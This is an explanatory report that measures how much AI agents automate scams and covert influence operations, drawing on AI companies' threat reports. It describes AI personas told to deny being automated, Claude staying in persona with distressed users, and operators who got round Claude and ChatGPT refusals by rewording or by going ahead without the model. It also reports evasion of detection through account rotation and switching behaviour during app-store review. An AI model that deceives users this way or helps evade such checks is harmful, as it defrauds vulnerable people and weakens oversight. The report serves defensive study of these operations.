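# Evidence and forecasts on fraud operations run end to end by AI agents

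## What an end-to-end operation is and how automation can be measured

Online scams use organised deception to take people's money, and covert influence operations use it to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. Both have needed many people to find targets, write messages, maintain fake accounts and answer replies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the writing and talking. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as messaging accounts, browsers or code. Researchers and AI companies have begun to ask whether agents could run a whole operation without human workers, and whether any already do.

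The word "automated" doesn't reliably show how much of a scam AI carries out. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested an AI tool that researched each recipient and wrote a personalised email meant to lure them into clicking a link. The fully automated emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts and far above the 12% for a control group. But the experiment measured clicks, and a fraudster still has to get money from the person who clicked. Measuring how much of a scam AI has taken over requires a list of the work a scam involves.

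### One scam in six stages

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Many of these scams are run from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Their account shows how a single scam moves through its pipeline, the series of stages that any such operation must complete.

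The operation starts with targeting, which is more about continually screening people out than picking names from a list. Within the first few conversations, workers had to learn a new contact's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue, and dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept doubting. Content consists of scripts, photographs, a fake trading site (one worker had heard that a copy cost a little over $200) and a persona, an invented identity used to talk to targets. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the scammers chose because most men would not ask about the details.

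Deployment means getting that content in front of people and keeping it from being removed. The scammers bought identities to register social media profiles, sent "wrong number" texts, and moved promising targets to encrypted apps, away from the platforms' safeguards. The next stage, conversation, takes most of the time. The scammers sent daily messages that mirrored the victim's interests for weeks or months, and brought up money late, under the guise of mentorship. On the rare video calls, a worker used face-swapping software or a stand-in took the worker's place.

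In the extraction stage, the criminals get the victim to pay. Senior staff took over at this point. They let the victim make small gains and even withdraw some real money, then pressed for larger sums. Whenever the victim tried to withdraw those, the staff invented fees or froze the account. Cash-out, the last stage, turns the payment into money the criminals can safely spend, usually through a long chain of transactions.

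The order of these stages can vary. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, set out a ten-link chain meant to cover both scams and influence operations. It begins with acquiring assets (internet addresses, phone numbers, accounts), whereas most earlier chains began with reconnaissance. They argue that an operation can hardly look anyone up on social media before it has an account. They also treat the links as modular, so an operation may skip some.

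Two shorter schemes recur in the evidence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sorts scams into ping (cold contact), zing (stirring up emotion) and sting (taking the money), most fully in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Gressel and colleagues use hook (first contact and filtering), line (building trust) and sinker (financial exploitation). They fit the six stages roughly like this:

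| Stage | Work in a romance-baiting scam | OpenAI | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing contacts, dropping poor prospects | Ping | Hook, early line |
| Content | Persona, pictures, scripts, fake trading site | All three | All three |
| Deployment | Getting accounts, sending first messages, avoiding bans | Ping | Hook |
| Conversation | Weeks of daily messages | Zing | Mostly line |
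| Extraction | Bringing the victim to pay, again and again | Mostly sting | Sinker |
| Cash-out | Laundering the payments | Not covered | Sinker |

The schemes divide a scam into stages by different criteria. OpenAI's terms describe the effect on the target, and a single message can be both ping and zing. Hook, line and sinker follow the division of labour inside the compound, where low-level workers must pass a victim up to a manager once the victim trusts the persona. The choice of scheme affects how a case is read. In "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, victims were already making ever larger payments for "tasks" during what OpenAI classes as the zing. The sting was only the last and largest demand, which the scammers called the "kill". On the six-stage list, extraction had begun well before that demand.

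### Where influence operations differ

An influence operation has no victim who pays, so it has no extraction or cash-out step, and many operations have no conversation step either. The remaining steps are choosing an audience, producing content and getting it seen. Success means reach or changed opinion, which is harder to show, and a high volume of posts guarantees neither. Nimmo and Hutchins mention the Chinese network Spamouflage, whose posts typically drew no engagement from accounts outside the operation. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Investigators often grade the spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation got beyond its own accounts.

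An operation with fewer stages leaves less for people to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in which one person's program had Claude, Anthropic's model, write Bengali headlines and stories in fixed batches, while another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube months ahead. Unlike a scam, the operation didn't require persuading a stranger to make a bank transfer. An influence operation can therefore be almost fully automated with much simpler tools than a scam needs, and still reach very few people.

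### Three levels of automation

An operation is AI-assisted when a person does each task and uses AI for parts of it. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is an example because its workers used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages to targets, forge documents and write internal announcements.

An operation is semi-automated when AI does some stages or some conversations alone and people do the rest. In Date Bait, for example, adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent targets on to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages shared the work. The handover is the point at which an automated conversation passes to a human worker. We can infer a good deal about what the criminals trust the AI to do from where the handover occurs.

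In an end-to-end operation, people set the goal and collect the proceeds but do no work on any individual victim or post. They still choose the country and the type of scam, put up the money, build or buy the software, order phone numbers in bulk, and repair the system when a platform blocks it. Emptying one pooled wallet every week counts as collecting proceeds, but routing each victim's transfer through a fresh set of accounts is work on individual victims. An operation that depends on a person to do that routing is semi-automated, however capable its chatbot is.

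These levels describe how people have arranged the work, not what the models can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this distinction for agents in general. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats the grade as a design decision, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Scam bosses make the same kind of decision. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates keep the sinker stage for their most skilled staff because one mistake there can waste weeks of grooming. The use of a human at that stage is evidence of caution, but only weak evidence that a model would fail there.

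### Four measures

"Semi-automated" can describe anything from a chatbot that greets people to an operation with one human left in it. Measuring where an operation falls in that range requires a unit, and the choice of unit can change the result considerably, even in lawful work. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined how businesses use Claude through its programming interface and found that automation made up 77% of transcripts. In the same data, automation was dominant in 97% of task types.

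The simplest way to measure automation in a scam is to count how many of the six stages AI runs. A stage should count only if no person works in it, because AI can be used at every stage without fully automating the scam. Jack Stubbs, an investigator at OpenAI, has said that his team found AI at every stage of ping, zing and sting, but he described most of the activity as ["fitting AI into an existing scam playbook"](#).

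 By that rule the typical operation he described at an OpenAI event, where scammers mainly want faster writing and more languages, would score low.

Messages are easier to count, but counting them overstates how much of an operation is automated, because messages are what AI produces most easily. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which some 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. The same apps employed gig workers to take the live video calls that Claude could not. When gig workers sent texts, they only tapped one of three replies that another model had drafted. An analyst can count those texts as human or AI messages, but has to state the rule.

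Labour hours come closer to what a scam boss cares about. The share automated is

1 − (human hours still worked ÷ human hours the same operation would need without AI).

The denominator is nearly always an estimate, because nobody runs the same operation again without agents. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) similarly estimates, for each task in ordinary occupations, the share of working time that an agent could take over. An agent's running time doesn't measure how much human labour it replaces. In one hacking sequence described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but four hours of computing might replace a week of someone's labour or only twenty minutes. Staffing figures give a rough upper limit on the share of labour that agents could replace. Gressel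 and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one Myanmar division of about 300 people worked on hook and line. If agents replaced all of them, about 40 people would remain, including those who take the victims' money.

The last unit is the consequential decision, one that changes whether a victim loses money or how much. In the espionage campaign, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to steal. Anthropic has tried to count decisions in ordinary coding sessions, using a classifier that lists every meaningful decision and attributes it to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Because the human share depends on which decisions are counted, a decision count means little without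 a list of the decisions it includes.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A romance-baiting group contacts 10,000 people in a month, and 50 of them end up paying. An AI agent handles targeting, content and conversation without human help. Staff buy and replace the accounts, take over the conversation with each of the 50 victims when it is time to ask for money, and launder the payments. The agent sends 196,000 messages and the staff send 4,000. The work would take 10,000 human hours without AI, but now takes 2,500: 1,000 on accounts, 1,000 on extraction and 500 on cash-out. Each paying victim involves five consequential decisions: whether to pursue this person, when to ask for money, how much to ask for, whether to allow an early withdrawal, and when to stop. The agent makes only the first.

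| Measure | Count | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Stages run by AI alone | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Messages | 196,000 of 200,000 | 98% |
| Labour hours | 7,500 of 10,000 saved | 75% |
| Consequential decisions | 50 of 250 | 20% |

Someone could accurately describe the operation as 98% or 20% automated, depending on which measure they chose. The share of consequential decisions made by the agent is also the easiest measure to manipulate. It rises from 20% to 98% if the agent's choice to pursue or drop each of the 10,000 contacts counts as consequential, because those choices far outnumber the staff's 200 decisions.

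The operation is not end-to-end, because a person handles every paying victim, but none of these numbers is enough to establish that. If the group also gave extraction and cash-out to the agent and kept its staff only to buy accounts in bulk, the operation would be end-to-end by the definition above. It would still use 1,000 human hours a month and score 90% on labour and five out of six on stages.

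### Can it, has it, does it pay

Three questions about such an operation are easy to confuse: whether AI can do the work, whether anyone has seen it do so in a real operation, and whether it would make more money than using people.

Experiments on people and simulations between models provide evidence on the first, usually for one or two stages at a time. The second needs evidence from real crime. Some comes from interviews and from threat reports, in which an AI company describes misuse it found and stopped on its own service. Threat reports are incomplete. OpenAI's main evidence on Date Bait was what the scammers typed, and a group running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use privately, may never appear in a report. Crime statistics count reported cases and losses, but victims seldom know whether a person or an AI was writing to them. Cost models estimate whether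 automation is profitable, and their results depend on wages, the price of AI and the money each method brings in.

The answers can differ at the same point in time, as they did for Gressel and colleagues. In their week-long trial with 22 participants, 46% installed a harmless app when an AI partner suggested it, against 18% for a human partner, so a model could do at least the trust-building. Yet they had no report of a syndicate automating the whole scam, or even all of the trust-building. Insiders said this was because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Those interviews date from late 2024 and 2025, and the researchers expected the price of access to keep falling.

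## Scams found by AI companies on their own services

The closest case to an end-to-end scam in the AI companies' threat reports is probably the network of dating apps mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 of these apps, aimed them at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people used the apps to talk with more than 4,700 personas run by Claude. In the scams that OpenAI described the same year, humans still asked the victims for money.

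### A dating app that sold the conversation

About three-quarters of the profiles in each app's feed were Claude personas, and users had no way to tell them from the real people. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users refilled with in-app coins. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, played recorded "video" when no real person was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

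The real people were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to reassure doubtful users. Claude was apparently set up to answer for the workers too, because tapping a suggested reply cancelled any message Claude was about to send.

The studio's staff also used Claude to build the apps and another company's image-editing model to make profile pictures. To get past the app stores, they added a screen controller that switched on only during store review, and they varied the names inside the code so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the apps to each other. This work was on the operation as a whole, so an end-to-end operation, as defined above, could include it.

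Anthropic's totals allow some rough arithmetic:

- Messages per user: 2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 94 in two weeks, or about 7 a day.
- Messages per persona: 2,360,000 ÷ 4,700 ≈ 502 in two weeks, or about 36 a day.

Both results are upper estimates, because the counts of users and personas are minimums. One worker could type the average persona's 36 short messages in under an hour. The operation saved labor by running thousands of personas at once, which together sent about 169,000 messages a day. If a worker could send one message a minute through a 12-hour shift (an assumed and perhaps generous rate), the same output would take about 230 workers. That is close to the roughly 260 people who did the hook and line work in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described.

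The operation was still not automated end to end, because the gig workers dealt with individual users. If the mix in the feed reflected the whole roster, about 1,600 real people worked alongside the 4,700 personas, though Anthropic gives neither the number of workers nor their share of the conversations. But a user who matched only with Claude personas and never insisted on a video call could have gone from the first message to the last payment without any person being involved.

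The way the apps took money made this possible. In romance-baiting, senior staff have to talk the victim into each large payment, whereas the dating apps sold the conversation itself. Each message used up part of the user's allowance, and the app's billing system collected the next payment without a person or a model having to persuade the user. If a persona made an odd remark, the studio risked losing only that user's next purchase of coins. The money came in as app purchases or through outside payment processors, so the studio apparently had no separate transfer from each victim to launder.

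Claude did not refuse the work either. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still replied in persona.

Anthropic notes that the case involved no new technique for misusing models. The studio had found a type of fraud that suited the models already available. Anthropic gives no revenue figure, but the studio probably earned less from each victim than an investment scam would, because a fake investment can take someone's life savings and people will spend much less on chat. The case is strong evidence that a model can hold thousands of deceptive conversations at once, but much weaker evidence that a model could talk someone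 into a large bank transfer.

Some other schemes also take money without persuading the victim to pay, and they don't need a language model to do it. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes guides that promise rewards for setting up cryptocurrency software. When people copy and run the code, it empties their wallets.

### Where people took over

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on Date Bait, a fake dating agency run by scammers who were very likely in Cambodia. They used ChatGPT to write adverts for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", and placed them on social media with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The first chatbot, acting as a receptionist, asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. Its work ended there, before the man had paid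 anything.

On Telegram, receptionist personas run partly by people and partly by software made the conversation romantic and then sexual. They invited the target to join a fake dating platform with a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on completing "missions". Once the target trusted the receptionists, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to buy a "VIP card", support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit.

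People made the decisions about money. Each day the scammers had ChatGPT write a report listing every victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final demand. The scammers calculated that value themselves. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct an invented data error. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and closed the case. The reports also tracked a "Reception Team", so even the chatbot stage seems to have needed staff.

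The contrast with the dating apps fits the idea that the payment method determines when the handover happens. Every payment in Date Bait was a bank or wallet transfer that needed a new excuse, so someone had to persuade the victim to make it. But the group also had workers available, so it may have had little reason to automate the mentors. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

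False Witness, described in the same report, was a recovery scam, in which scammers charge fraud victims for help getting their money back. These scammers posed as at least six law firms and built a copy of the FBI's internet crime complaint site. They told targets that the International Criminal Court supervised their work and that they would charge nothing until the money was recovered. Then they asked for a 15% "service fee", account deposits or consultation fees, often in cryptocurrency.

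The False Witness workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. They also had it forge bar association cards and write confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. AI greatly expanded whom they could impersonate, letting them pass as American attorneys. It reduced their labour much less, because a worker still had to read each exchange, choose the next step and send the message.

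This division of labour changed little in the scam cases that OpenAI reported between early 2025 and mid-2026. In OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), a group used Cambodian accounts to translate and generate short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. The group often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf.

OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a task scam, which offers high pay for trivial online work and then charges the "employee" to unlock the earnings. The scammers texted apparently random British phone numbers, moved anyone who answered to WhatsApp and then passed them to a "mentor" on Telegram. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate the conversations. The introductory messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine lines that would suit any target,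 so the scammers could reuse them without AI.

By October 2025, some groups were getting more output from each worker. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Cambodian operation that invited targets to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts, posing as an "investment expert" and several investors, chatted about their trades. The scammers had written the whole discussion in advance and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Workers in another operation pasted what appeared to be a target's messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as the fake persona. These workers were doing little more than copying text between two windows, which simple software could do instead.

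People also handled deployment, with AI as an adviser. A group that was very likely in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through adverts, and had it check the adverts against a platform's published rules. After WhatsApp banned one operation's investment groups, the operators generated messages telling their targets that a competitor had made false reports. OpenAI concluded that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to increase their scale and efficiency.

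The network that OpenAI reported in July 2026, probably based in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, followed the same pattern. This network, described earlier as AI-assisted, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. Its workers also used ChatGPT to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, accommodation, meals and work permits. These adverts are better evidence than the chat logs that people held the conversations, because a group that had automated its chats would have little reason to fly workers in.

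### The cases of August 2025

The dating apps seem less sudden given four fraud cases from the previous summer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) presents these cases together as "an end-to-end fraud supply chain". This differs from the definition of "end-to-end" given earlier, because the cases involved separate actors who each worked on only one part of a fraud.

One case was a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams, with more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models, recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent replies, and could produce images for fake profiles. The users were the bot's customers, presumably many of them scammers, so the figure doesn't show how many victims there were. A customer asked the bot for a message, perhaps a compliment for a particular target, and then sent it. By April 2026, the Claude personas on the dating apps were sending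 their own messages, while the gig workers working alongside them still chose from drafts that a model supplied, much as the bot's customers had.

In the second case, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum connected Claude to stealer logs, the files that malicious software copies from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited those sites, and built a profile of their behaviour. This automates part of targeting, using information that a scam worker would otherwise have to get from the victim in conversation. Anthropic does not describe any scam that used the profiles.

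The third actor ran an invite-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to maintain it. The shop's software switched between three card-checking services and spaced out its requests to avoid detection. In the fourth case, an actor used Claude to help build a service selling synthetic identities, which scammers could use to open accounts. AI did the programming in both cases, and ordinary software then did the daily work. The same 2025 report also describes a computer intrusion, rather than a scam, in which Claude analysed an organisation's stolen financial records to suggest how much ransom to demand.

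Anthropic chose both the Telegram bot and the dating apps because they were notable, so the step from one to the other is not good evidence of a steady trend. The Poipet network, which OpenAI disrupted in 2026, was still at the AI-assisted level.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The other large companies have mostly described methods, with less detail about who did the work in any one operation. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) describes fake online shops that use customer service chatbots after the victim has paid. The chatbots stall buyers with scripted excuses to delay chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment. Chatbots are well suited to this task because it only requires keeping the buyer waiting.

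Google describes gangs that register email accounts in bulk under official-sounding names, send fake meeting invitations, and then pose as police in high-pressure voice or video calls. It does not attribute those calls to AI. In the summary of its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) describes AI as a "force multiplier for malicious activity", a judgement about the general trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a move towards industrial-scale use of generative models, but it is mainly about breaking into computers. Meta mainly supplied leads in these cases. Its messaging service WhatsApp gave OpenAI the tip that led to the Poipet network.

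### The cases by stage

In this table, "human" means people did the work and the company reported no AI in it. "Assisted" means people used AI, and "automated" means no person worked on the individual victim at that stage. The dates are those of the companies' reports, except for GTG-15001, which is dated April 2026, when Anthropic observed the activity.

| Case | Targeting | Content | Deployment | Conversation | Extraction | Cash-out |
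|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Number, June 2025 | Human (random numbers) | Assisted | Human | Stock messages, then assisted | Assisted | Not reported |
| Four separate actors, August 2025 | Automated (victim profiling) | Assisted (Telegram bot) | Assisted (synthetic identities) | Assisted (Telegram bot) | Not reported | Assisted (card shop) |
| Date Bait, February 2026 | Human | Assisted | Human | Automated, then mixed | Assisted | Not reported |
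| False Witness, February 2026 | Human | Assisted | Human | Assisted | Assisted | Not reported |
| GTG-15001, April 2026 | Automated (app feed) | Assisted | Assisted | Automated for most profiles | Automated (billing) | App payments |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | Not reported | Assisted | Human | Assisted | Assisted | Not reported |

The last column is nearly empty because laundering money seldom involves using a chatbot. The card shop fits that column only loosely, since it sold stolen card details and did not launder victims' payments.

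### The limits of a provider's view

The table can't be used to estimate what proportion of scams are automated. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, which favours unusual degrees of automation. OpenAI's statement about all the scam operations it banned in 2025 is a better guide to ordinary practice, but it too covers only the operations OpenAI caught.

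AI companies find some scams through luck or the scammers' carelessness. An independent researcher told Anthropic about the Telegram bot, and an OpenAI investigator received one of the Wrong Number text messages. Some of the workers in Date Bait gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The dating apps sent Claude nothing so revealing. If automated operations generally look like ordinary companion apps to the AI company, it is more likely to miss them than crews who tell a chatbot about their work. Company reports would then underrepresent automated operations, while the preference for novel cases would overrepresent them, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

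Each company also sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly banning groups that appeared to use several AI models. The dating-app studio gave different companies' models separate jobs, and the provider of the small model that drafted the gig workers' replies would have seen what looked like an AI-assisted operation. Tasks marked "human" in the table may likewise have been done by another provider's model.

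Anthropic could count the messages that Claude handled for the dating apps, so those totals are fairly reliable. Estimates of victims and money are less so. OpenAI judged that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own inputs suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those inputs, and workers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings that help confirm the False Witness scam existed, but the warnings don't show how much of it AI did. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, but that ratio depends on how much of the scammers' use OpenAI recognises.

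Open-weight models leave the largest gap in what AI companies can detect, because a group that runs one on its own machines sends no messages to any AI company. In a surveillance case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a phone-monitoring platform for the state intelligence service, then ran the finished system on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the development work with Claude, but the platform stayed in use. A scam group could build its chat software the same way, and Anthropic would see some programming requests but none of the conversations with victims.

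## Influence operations found by AI companies

An influence operation doesn't have to collect payments, so it avoids the stage where scammers most often bring in a person. Several of the operations that AI companies exposed in 2026 had automated most of their writing and some of their publishing. Few of them reached a real audience, and those that did mostly relied on radio stations, news sites or social media accounts that already had one.

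### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the six-category Breakout Scale to grade the reach of influence operations. Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) so that researchers could compare operations as soon as they found them, using only evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
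| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media have amplified it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have amplified it |
| Six | It has triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The category depends on where content spread, not how many people saw it. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional Argentine news sites had published some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. An operation whose tweets get 150,000 views can rank lower if no news outlet picks them up.

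### Comments written in batches

The two least automated cases, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), are groups of accounts likely run from China. In "Data Center Bandwagon", operators had ChatGPT write short comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. Fake-looking accounts on X then posted the comments beside links to real news stories. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" asked for a set number of comments in a colloquial tone, within a character limit. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

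The Data Center Bandwagon operators likely worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They also wanted to automate deployment, and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms. Their work reports were largely about keeping accounts active by building everyday personas, holding backup accounts and hiding the coordination from Facebook. People still chose the topics and audiences, and apparently did most of the posting. OpenAI rated the activity Category One because most posts drew little or no engagement.

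Anthropic banned an operator in Kenya who worked in much the same way, supplying the talking points and hashtags and having Claude write exactly 50 tweets at a time. The operator also used the same template to promote shops. That campaign was also Category One.

"Fish Food" reached a much larger audience with the same method. It was a content farm for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its main user generated the uneven batch of posts mentioned earlier, seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, and the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

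This is the closest the companies' reports come to a controlled comparison, because one model wrote all the tweets at once. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one but about 2,600 times as many views. So something besides follower counts probably mattered, perhaps resharing or the wording, but six tweets are too few to tell.

OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts, so the posting may have been manual or scripted. People certainly did the planning. The same user had ChatGPT translate and edit proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, including one for a network of local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three.

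### Fake newsrooms and fake crowds

In the French operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54002, an advertising agency named LKM Company used one Claude account to run about 70 fake local news sites. Each request specified the same machine-readable format, exact lengths and three or four internal links, so that a program could publish the result directly. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude had rewritten many of them from real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

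The network therefore wrote and published articles without a person working on each one. People chose the countries and the political line, which changed depending on who was paying. To spread the links, the network had one X account for each site and more than 250 others that posted comments. Anthropic does not say how much of that posting was automated. It rated the operation Category Two because it found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

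GTG-84005, a platform aimed at Malaysia, automated more of the deployment. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and "warmed up" each one by making it behave like an ordinary user before it joined a campaign. It also kept changing the accounts' cookies and internet addresses, which X could otherwise use to detect them. The operators loaded census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty. A pipeline rewrote articles for a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse", including some from Russian and Chinese state outlets, and removed any mention of those sources.

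The operators decided whom to promote and whom to attack. They had Claude write dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude refused, they negotiated milder wording and continued. The controls also let a user set how many artificial views to give each target, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. Even accurate figures would be little evidence of real readership, since the software was built to inflate them. This operation was also Category Two.

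### One person and two scripts

The Bangladeshi operation described earlier, GTG-54006, came closest to running end to end. Its program requested batches from Claude, each containing 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic's minimum totals of 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts equal 100 batches. The volume was not enormous, since a hired writer producing five stories a day would finish 300 in 60 working days. The main advantage was that one person in a rural district didn't need a writer or anyone to upload the videos.

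That person chose the party to support (the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024), the audience (rural supporters with limited literacy) and the tone ("hot and aggressive"), and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. These tasks concern the operation as a whole, so the definition of an end-to-end operation allows them. If the YouTube script worked as designed, nobody had to handle individual videos there. The pictures, which Claude could not make, and the livestreams on Facebook and TikTok may have taken more manual work.

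Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, so Category Two may fit better. The Category Three rating is therefore weak evidence that this operation reached more people than the French or Malaysian one.

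### An agent posing as a real activist

GTG-84006 was one of the very few of these operations that tried to hold conversations, and it did so while impersonating someone its targets knew. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the NCRI. The operators shared an AI agent called "Viktor", built on Claude. They had it copy a real activist's Telegram account, read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. Anthropic calls the account "AI-assisted", so a person may have checked or written some of the messages.

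The agent had memory files listing banned words, approved sources, account rules and ways to avoid detection, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operation also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. It used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. Another automated pipeline ran networks of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules.

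People still controlled the doctrine and approvals. One operator loaded the MEK's founding texts into the agent's memory for colleagues to reuse, a committee approved material, and correctors sent work up to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media. GTG-84006 is probably the most automated of these operations by number of stages, since AI had a large role in targeting, content, deployment and conversation. The Bangladeshi operation probably ranks higher by the share of labour AI did, because it had no committee, correctors or managers.

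The content spread through the group's own television, radio and social media outlets, and Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale. That rating is of little use for judging the impersonation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure, such as operations built on individual conversations. The impersonation accounts sent one invented news headline to just over 30 contacts, but a message that appears to come from a trusted activist may do more to recruit people inside Iran than a video seen by thousands of strangers.

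### Hundreds of staff alongside local models

In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much larger Chinese effort that still depended on human staff. It had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams ran thousands of fake accounts and had tried open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. The reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used.

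ChatGPT refused a user's request to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

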